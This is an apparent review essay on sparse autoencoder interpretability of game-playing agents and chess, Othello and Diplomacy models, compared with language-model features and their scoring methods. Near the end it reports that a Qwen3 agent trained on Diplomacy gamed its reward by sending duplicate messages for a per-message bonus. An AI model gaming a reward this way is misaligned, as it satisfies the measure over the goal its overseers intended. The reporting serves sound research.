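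### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found readable parts only when they had trained the agent on many levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops readable features for one kind of thing, such as objects or visual patterns, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but has simple rules and only a few visual patterns. The hypothesis would therefore explain why the third layer, which locates objects, was readable while the layers before and after it were much less so.

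To test the idea, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged whether eight features from each network were interpretable. The table gives averages over the two networks for each number of levels, and the last column also averages over the two judges.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
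|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

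The result also follows partly from the rating rule. The judges marked a feature down if it made the value depend on irrelevant things such as background objects. A network that has memorised 100 levels uses the background in this way, because it shows how far the agent has come. Such a feature might have a clear meaning, such as "this is the hill near the end of level 12", and still fail. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence that agents trained on few levels rely on the wrong objects than that their features are hard to read.

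### Dead features in Ms. Pacman agents

DuPlessie was the first to apply autoencoders to an Atari agent, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward after each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It played Ms. Pacman, in which the player collects points in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Every fifth frame, it received the screen as input and selected one of nine joystick positions.

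After 20,000 training games, the agent averaged 2,227 points. DuPlessie had it play another 20,000 games and trained a TopK dictionary on the activations of its last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. The dictionary has 2,048 features, with 50 active at a time. Because the step from this layer to the output is linear, a feature with strength f and direction d adds f × Wd to the nine estimates, where W is the output layer's weight matrix. Researchers can therefore calculate which moves a feature favours without running an experiment.

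One feature, active on 1.05% of frames, fires when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. It favours continuing left or turning up over turning back. Another, active on 2.39% of frames, fires whenever the player is losing its last life. The game ignores the joystick at that point, so DuPlessie argues that the network learned a concept that brings no benefit. The feature can't raise the score, but it can still help in training, because a deep Q-network learns by predicting future reward, and recognising the end of the game lets it correctly predict that no more reward is coming.

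About 80% of the 2,048 features never fired in 1,000 test games. In a follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 agents with one dictionary each and found that 70 to 85% of the features were dead. In 17 of the 24 dictionaries, fewer than 512 features were alive, so there were fewer working features than neurons in the layer. This is some evidence against the idea that the layer uses superposition to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. DuPlessie didn't score the neurons for comparison.

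Because 50 features are active on every frame, dead features also make the live ones fire more often. With 80% of the dictionary dead, the remaining 410 or so are active on 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that fire on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. Many of the live features fired less often than this, because a few very active ones raise the average. Most of the features in the favourable range seemed interpretable on inspection, though a large minority did not.

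The agents' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411, and the best agents tended to have dictionaries with a moderate number of live features. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 data points explained 33% of the variance in score (27% after adjusting for the number of fitted terms), with p = 0.0146. DuPlessie suggests that the number of live features may approach the "true" number of features the game requires.

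This is a strong claim to base on 24 points and a curve that nobody has tested on new agents. An agent's skill also determines which parts of the game it reaches, and therefore how varied its dictionary's training frames are. The number of live features may depend on the training method too, since DuPlessie describes no step for reviving dead features, such as the ghost gradients that Spies and colleagues used on mazes. If the game had a true number of features, the number of live features should stay about the same when the dictionary is twice as large or k is 25 instead of 50, but DuPlessie reports only one setting.

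One feature fires both when the player is heading for the power-up in the top right corner and when the player could turn to eat a ghost there. DuPlessie points out that a shortage of features can't explain this overlap, since well over 1,000 were unused. This suggests that the dictionaries were not finding every concept they had room for.

### The Game of Hidden Rules

Researchers can make concepts easier to check by building them into the task. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts objects into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. Their board starts with nine objects, and one of two rules determines the correct bucket for each shape.

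| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket, so one move is enough to tell which rule applies. An ideal agent guesses wrong on its first move half the time and then makes no more mistakes. The actual agent is a six-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional hidden state, trained first on a script's successful moves and then with reinforcement learning. It reads the current board and up to eight earlier rounds, then outputs an object's coordinates followed by a bucket.

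Tan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the hidden states at the points where the agent chooses a coordinate or a bucket. Its loss has an unusual third term:

‖ĥ − h‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + …) + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖².

Here h is the hidden state, ĥ its reconstruction and z the list of feature strengths. ℓ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and G is a linear layer that predicts these scores from the features. With α = 0.1, this term pushes the dictionary to keep the information that determines the agent's choice.

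They scored eight concepts, which were the four shapes and four buckets the agent might choose. For each concept, they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured how often at least one of them fired when the concept was present. This measure resembles the board reconstruction score of Karvonen and colleagues, but with a looser precision requirement.

| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
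|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The feature groups for buckets have perfect recall but low precision. If the agent chooses bucket 2 in 250 of 1,000 decisions, a group with these scores fires on all 250 and on about 237 others. Each feature is right at least 80% of the time, but the group combines their false positives. The averages imply F1 scores of about 0.68 for buckets and 0.75 for shapes, so buckets do worse overall despite their perfect recall.

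Two aspects of the design favour high recall. First, the dictionary has more than 8,700 features, and the researchers computed the scores on 10,000 decisions. A feature that fires on only one of those decisions has a precision of 1 for whatever shape and bucket the agent chose there. The paper doesn't mention choosing features on one set of decisions and scoring them on another, which would remove such chance matches. Second, the chosen bucket is part of the action, and the third loss term trains the features to predict the action scores. Training a second dictionary with α = 0 would show how many of these concepts appear without that term.

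The hidden rule itself has no score, and the evidence for it comes from individual features. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Another is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2, which is always accepted in the examples and is correct only under rule 1. Tan and colleagues connect these features to the agent's strategy of trying one rule and switching if it fails.

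Both features could also represent only the move. An agent that already knows the rule puts squares in bucket 2 only when rule 1 applies, so a "square to bucket 2" feature would always coincide with success. A feature for the rule would be active for all four shapes under rule 1 and inactive under rule 2. The researchers could measure this with their existing labels. They also did not edit any features to see whether the agent would switch rules.

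### Autoencoders on a Procgen agent

Procgen is a set of 16 randomly generated video games that includes a later version of CoinRun. As of December 2026, the only published autoencoders on a Procgen policy appear to be those in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a forum post based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. The post's agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. Its small convolutional network is modelled on the CoinRun agent's and was trained for about 800 million steps.

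In Procgen's Maze game, Mini and colleagues had earlier found channels that respond to the cheese, the agent's only goal. In Heist, the same channels respond to every key and to the gem, at different average levels. Swapping one target for another in an otherwise identical maze barely changed how the channels' averages rose and fell over time, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. In an open maze without locks, the agent normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time.

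They propose that strongly negative activations mark regions the agent still has to visit, and that these activations rise towards zero as it collects things. Setting the activations to zero in all but one arm of a maze sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. If so, a general increase in the activations would make the maze look as though the agent had already collected the blue key.

Superposition could explain the shared channels, so the researchers trained autoencoders to see whether each target had its own direction. They trained five for each of the third and fourth convolutional layers, with four times as many features as channels and the same dictionary at every location. When the reconstructions replaced the activations, the agent's performance was 102% and 99.6% of the original. Like the channels, a single feature could redirect the agent towards several different targets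 when forced to different strengths at one location, and no feature specialised in one target. The researchers conclude that the sharing is a real property of the network.

That conclusion depends on the dictionaries being sparse, and the post doesn't report how many features were active. A dictionary with four features per channel can reproduce a layer perfectly by copying it, using one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values. These dictionaries explained nearly 100% of the variance, which is consistent with copying. Most of the successful edits also needed strengths beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, as the post acknowledges. A series of dictionaries with increasingly strong sparsity penalties would be a fairer test, especially if they were compared with the linear probes, which identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the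 third layer.

Researchers have studied other agents of this kind without sparse dictionaries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined the raw channels of a Procgen Maze network. They found channels for walls, paths and corners in the first layer, but none for the cheese in that layer or the next one they examined. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* analyses a gridworld agent through the vectors that represent its observations. Apart from the Sokoban agent, no gridworld policy seems to have a published dictionary.

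### Why policies are harder to test

A policy's activations come from its own play, whereas the dictionaries for Othello and chess transcripts were trained on games that existed before the network did. A good CoinRun agent rarely falls into lava, so its dictionary's training data contains few examples of what the network does near a fatal mistake. Changing the agent also changes the data, which makes dictionaries for two agents hard to compare. DuPlessie added some variety by repeating the agent's previous action 25% of the time, but the frames still came from one style of play.

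Successive frames are also nearly identical. If each frame has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, 10,000 consecutive frames determine an average about as precisely as 256 independent ones. Splitting such frames at random puts near-copies of the training data in the test set, so researchers need to put each game entirely in one set or the other. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), which trains a dictionary on a policy for groups of robots, also checks whether each feature's correlation with a behaviour holds across several separate sets of trajectories. It scores the feature by taking the mean of the absolute correlations and subtracting their standard deviation. With three sets, a feature with a correlation of 0.6 in each scores 0.6, while one with correlations of 0.9,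 0.9 and 0 scores 0.18.

Agents can play some games with only a few signals, which leaves little to decompose. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. In the next 64-neuron layer, the agents used between 1 and 11 neurons for Pong, 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. Agents with trainable convolutions used 55 to 64 in Pong, so the low counts don't carry over directly to such agents.

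A lack of distinct situations also makes features ambiguous. One of DuPlessie's clearest features fires most strongly when the player leaves the bottom right corner after taking the power-up there. It might represent "just took a power-up" or only "in this corner, facing this way". Moving the power-up elsewhere in the maze would separate the two, and random level generation does this automatically.

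Reward marks success without specifying the goal. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, an agent that runs to the right earns as much reward as one that looks for the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, although Hilton and colleagues had found a coin detector in theirs. A dictionary with no coin feature could therefore describe Trinh and Nguyen's agent accurately but miss a real feature of Hilton's.

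Labels taken from behaviour have a different weakness, because a probe may be able to predict them from the agent's situation alone. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes probes that predict an agent's current goal with high accuracy in Craftax, a survival game. Baseline probes were just as accurate, because what the agent can see and is carrying usually makes the best next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not change its goal.

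The game program could supply better labels, since it tracks the position of every coin, key and ghost. None of the Atari or Procgen dictionaries has been scored on how well its features cover such labels. Work on robots has begun to use a similar check. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores features against events extracted from recordings of the robot's behaviour, and warns that a policy may not form clean concepts for a dictionary to find.

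## Whether game features are easier to interpret than language features

A program that implements a game's rules can test a proposed meaning for a feature on millions of positions, but no such program exists for most language-model features. This makes game features easier to check, but not necessarily easier to interpret. A game feature may have an exact meaning that no player would think to look for, while any reader can recognise a language feature that responds to a single word.

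### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use the same kind of dictionary and the same score for a game-playing network and a language model, with activations taken from about the same relative depth in each. No published study appears to have done this. The table shows the chess dictionaries of Karvonen and colleagues alongside the main language dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, which are for Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B.

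| | Chess | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | After 6 of 8 | 12 of 26 |
| Numbers per activation | 512 | 2,304 |
| Dictionary features | 4,096 or 8,192 | 73,728 |
| Interpretability score | F1 against facts computed from the rules | Accuracy of predictions based on an automatic label |

Both studies included the ordinary ReLU autoencoder, but their setups otherwise have little in common. Layer depth alone could produce a difference in results, since Zhang found far fewer Othello features with nearly perfect rules in the last layers than in the first.

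Sparsity is harder to match between the two domains. He et al. call it a key difference because their Othello features were active far more often than language-model features, especially as the board filled up. They acknowledge that their training was probably not optimal, but a position with 40 discs also has more to describe than a typical word does. If both dictionaries could use only 32 features at a time, the Othello dictionary would have to combine or drop more facts. A fair test would therefore compare the two over a range of sparsity levels.

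### Arguments on each side

Game features may be easier to interpret than language features because games have finite rules, exact labels and a spatial layout. In a network with one vector per square, the squares where a feature is active help narrow down its possible meanings. But some features have no location. Lin and colleagues found two in the last layer of the chess network BT4 that tend to be active across the whole board, one when the network predicts a win with high confidence and the other when it predicts a loss. Games with finite rules can also involve many concepts, since players can combine simple facts into any number of patterns.

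Language features are arguably easier to interpret because both people and language models can name patterns in text, while recognizing board patterns takes expertise. Huben found Othello boards hard to read by eye, and two of the three people who rated BT4's features had chess ratings above 2000. Researchers label thousands of language features automatically, while Lin and colleagues wrote their rules by hand after looking at the most active squares. Press and Golubev's results suggest that automatic labelling would be difficult in chess and Go, because explanations proposed directly by a language model scored only half as well as the best set of short programs.

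*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) gives another reason to expect dictionaries to work better on language. Many concepts in text are rare, and sparse dictionaries are designed to find features that are rarely active. A useful game concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The chess results partly support this. Dictionaries did very well on en passant captures, which are seldom available, and much worse on the positions of single pieces. But they also did poorly on forks, which were hard to detect with linear probes too, so rarity isn't the only factor.

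### How researchers score language features

The usual method is automatic interpretation, or autointerp. Korznikov and colleagues used the following version.

1. They picked 200 working features at random from each dictionary.
2. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that activated it strongly, and the model wrote a short description.
3. A second copy of the model read the description and 100 new passages, 50 of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did.
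4. The score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5.

Other versions change the third step. In "fuzzing", which Heap and colleagues mainly used, researchers mark some words in each passage, and the model judges whether those words activated the feature. In the older "simulation" method, the model predicts the feature's strength at every word, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real values. Simulation is more demanding but requires more computation.

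A vague description of a feature can score very well when the inactive passages in the test are random. Suppose a feature activates only on mentions of Beethoven, which occur in 5 of every 10,000 passages, and its description is "classical music", which fits 100 of every 10,000, including those 5. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, the description correctly classifies all the active passages and, on average, about 49.5 of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.995. But only 5 of every 100 passages that fit the description activate the feature, so its precision across all passages is 0.05.

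Zhang's rules for Othello features had a similar weakness, because Zhang also fitted them to balanced samples. But a researcher can apply a rule to every position in a dataset with very little computation, which would expose the false alarms. Having a language model judge every passage in a large text collection takes far more computation.

### High scores without learning

Heap and colleagues tested whether autointerp can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights. They trained TopK dictionaries on each version, with 32 features active at a time, and scored 100 features per dictionary.

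The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. They were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A likely explanation is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so a dictionary can learn a feature for a single word. Such a feature is easy to describe and predict even though the network has learned nothing.

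A second measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activity is on one word and 2 bits if it is split equally among four. In trained networks, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, the spread was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

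Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal analyses, like dictionaries, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

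Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. Restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90, but this result is less damaging than it first seems because the restricted dictionaries were only partly random. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. It could therefore have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

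Results were worse under stricter restrictions. When the researchers froze the encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. For one dictionary design, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.79 with the partial restriction and to about 0.6 with either the encoder or the decoder frozen. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

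On their more realistic artificial data, where some features were much rarer than others, TopK dictionaries recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Several game studies, including those on BT4 and the Sokoban agent, used TopK, so the lowest figures may not apply to them.

### Whether the scores can rank dictionaries

Autointerp scores are at least repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one dictionary five times with different random seeds and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin estimates that two single scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and restricted dictionaries is therefore probably real, if their noise was similar.

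But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other scores on artificial data with known features, but couldn't check autointerp this way because artificial features have no text to describe. In another test, Chanin trained four variants of one dictionary design, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and autointerp wasn't one of them.

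Two of the standard benchmarks did worse. Both measure how selectively researchers can change a classifier's behaviour by removing dictionary features. At some settings, their scores fell as the dictionaries trained, which would mean training made the dictionaries worse.

The most reliable benchmark that Chanin tested trains simple classifiers on a few dictionary features at a time, using 113 labelled datasets. It is also the most similar to the chess and Othello scores, because it compares features with labels that people chose in advance. Like those scores, it therefore misses features that match none of the labels.

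Games could help test autointerp. A language model could describe a chess feature from positions written as text, and a program could check the description against every position in a large set. This check would provide the known answers that Chanin's artificial data couldn't.

### Why the chess scores collapse on an untrained network

Rule-based scores look much better on the same test. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced the trained chess network with a random one, the board reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.01. The two kinds of score reward different features, so this doesn't mean that game features are clearer.

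Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their dictionary features reflected surface properties, such as the presence of particular characters in the transcript. Their scores mostly leave out these features, but autointerp would probably rate them highly whether or not the network was trained. Autointerp scores for the random chess network might therefore not collapse.

Using rules to define the list of facts doesn't guarantee that an untrained network will score much lower than a trained one, either. The random chess network scored 0.93 on whether the player still has a queen, almost as high as the trained network. In BT4, the input includes the position of every piece, so a dictionary for an untrained copy would probably still contain nearly perfect pawn detectors. Untrained networks score much lower when the list consists of facts that a network has to work out and that are hard to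 guess from the input.

Researchers could build a language test on the same principle by choosing facts that can't be determined from any single word, such as which of two people a pronoun refers to. A random network should do badly on this test too.

Size may also contribute to the contrast. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models they tested. The chess and Othello networks are even smaller, with about 25 million parameters, so autointerp might separate trained from random networks better at that size, even on ordinary text.

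### Neurons as a rival to dictionaries

If a network's own units are already easy to interpret, a dictionary adds little. The evidence from games is mixed. Chess players rated BT4's dictionary features as far more consistent than its neurons, but single channels in the Sokoban agent predicted the next move better than dictionary features did.

Opinion on whether neurons in language models are interpretable has shifted quickly. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability scale, and that an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, about 90% of neuron sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

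Part of the increase comes from how Cammarata defines one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats this as one job that grew by association, while a stricter judge might count two. He also warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

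Tigges and colleagues studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which a router chooses which experts process each word. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, although this was against random text, the same easy comparison as in the Beethoven example. In a harder test, the researchers removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

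The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the first test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is clear, a complete explanation of one prediction could be very long. The reply did not test the 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons mean, not how many are needed.

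How interpretable a neuron seems also depends on how researchers judge it. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and the other about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. BT4's neurons might seem more interpretable if players could see which moves each neuron makes more likely, because the published ratings cover only how consistent and complex its activity on the board appears.

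In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods do. This resembles the result from Sokoban, where editing channels worked at least as well as editing along probe directions. Neurons usually beat keyword search at detecting harmful text but fell short of classifiers trained on labelled examples.

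### The network matters as well as the domain

Dictionaries don't consistently outperform the network's own units on games, which is evidence against their being better suited to games in general. The design of the network probably explains some of the variation. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, he judged 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

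The same effect appears on a smaller scale in chess. In Yang and colleagues' study, neurons in an ordinary mixture of experts scored clearly higher on board reconstruction than neurons in a standard chess network. Since both networks played chess, the difference came from the network.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router may partly explain why neurons look selective. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two such language models looked unusually selective only on the words that the router sent them. Grouping the same words with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that receives only certain inputs has fewer chances to respond to unrelated ones. Goodfire's model, which Tigges and colleagues studied, may behave differently because its routing depends much less on the word itself.

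These comparisons don't explain why BT4's neurons did so badly. The Sokoban study measured F1 for a few simple facts, while the BT4 study relied on players' judgements of how consistent the activity looked. Scoring BT4's neurons against the same 21 rules as its dictionary features would show how much of the difference comes from the method of judging.

### Diplomacy, a game played in language

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players compete for territory and negotiate alliances. It is a mixed case, because a program can compute the state of the board, but the negotiations are ordinary text. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a language dictionary to study how a model's play changed during training.

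Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B to play the game in two runs of 25 steps each, and only one run improved. They produced 6,400 game records and based most of their analysis on 900 from the successful run. They rewarded the model mainly for gaining supply centres, the places on the map that count towards winning, and gave it a small bonus of 0.02 for each message it sent.

The dictionary came from a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma processed the game records, and the dictionary's roughly 262,000 features served as automatic tags for the text. The study therefore describes what Qwen3 wrote and did, not how it represented the game internally.

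1. Yan and colleagues recorded which features were active on the player's own messages, reasoning and commands.
2. They looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training.
3. A language model described these features and rated how interesting they were.
4. It then grouped similar features into broader hypotheses, such as "the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona".

For comparison, another set of language models summarised the records and proposed hypotheses without using a dictionary. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated whether each source's hypotheses were helpful and whether they were interpretable. Separately, three language models predicted which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis as a hint.

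| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Significantly helped model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but the model judges found them least useful. The passages were only 250 tokens long, which puts hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. The groups also had an advantage over single features because the researchers had already removed the features rated uninteresting. Filtering single features in the same way improved their results, but the groups still did better.

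The judges' task was also fairly easy. If a hypothesis said that imperial language increased, the later passage came from places where the imperial features were active, while the earlier one was random. A judge only had to spot the imperial language, so the test mainly measured whether the description fit the features. When both passages were random, the average gain for features was still 7%, compared with 8%, which suggests that some of the benefit was real.

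### People and play

Yan and colleagues then gave a similar task to 32 volunteers. The volunteers scored above the baseline with seven of the 12 hypotheses based on features and one of the six from summaries. Their accuracy was 52 points above the baseline with a hint about dividing the map into spheres of influence, and 28 points below it with a hint about negotiating in foreign languages. Several of the passages for the second hint contained no foreign language.

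Yan and colleagues conclude that some features that seem helpful may be worse than useless to people, but the evidence for harm is weak. They collected 277 responses across 18 hypotheses, an average of about 15 each at most. The published gains all imply the same baseline of about 48%, so they don't appear to be measured against the same passages shown without the hint. A hint paired with unusually hard passages would therefore look harmful even if it made no difference.

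The researchers added ten of the feature-based hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 agent playing France, and its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with the hypotheses and ten without them. If the published spreads (8.06 and 2.24) are standard deviations, ten games per group would give a p-value of about 0.06, while the reported value fits 20 games per group.

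The result suggests that the hypotheses contained useful advice, but not that the features had to be interpreted correctly to produce it. A control group given ten general strategy tips would help to separate these two claims. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested all ten hypotheses together rather than individually.

The dictionary did reveal some specific behaviour that a program could confirm. One feature tracked duplicate messages, which earned the message bonus. Another tracked duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing, so the habit seems to have spread beyond the rewarded action. Keyword searches supported the interpretations of both features. A third tracked whether the agent correctly used the command that ends a game phase. It distinguished the successful run from the failed one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged, though the researchers had only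 one run of each.

### Testing both kinds of feature in one network

These results concern text and commands, so they don't show whether features for the board would be easier to interpret than features for the negotiations. A language model that plays Diplomacy would still be a good way to test this. Researchers could train a dictionary on the model's own activations, so that both kinds of feature came from the same network, layer and dictionary. The game program could label facts about the board, and people could label facts about the messages, such as whether a player is making a threat.

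The facts on the two lists would need to be about equally common, because F1 depends on how often a fact is true, and about equally hard to read directly from the prompt. Researchers could then compare dictionary features with neurons and linear probes on both lists, and repeat the test on a copy of the network with random weights.

Current evidence supports only the claim that exact rules make some meanings easier to verify. A matched test that still found clearer features for board facts would be direct evidence that game features are easier to interpret, at least in the network tested. If game and language features scored about the same, the apparent clarity of game features would more likely come from the quality of their labels.
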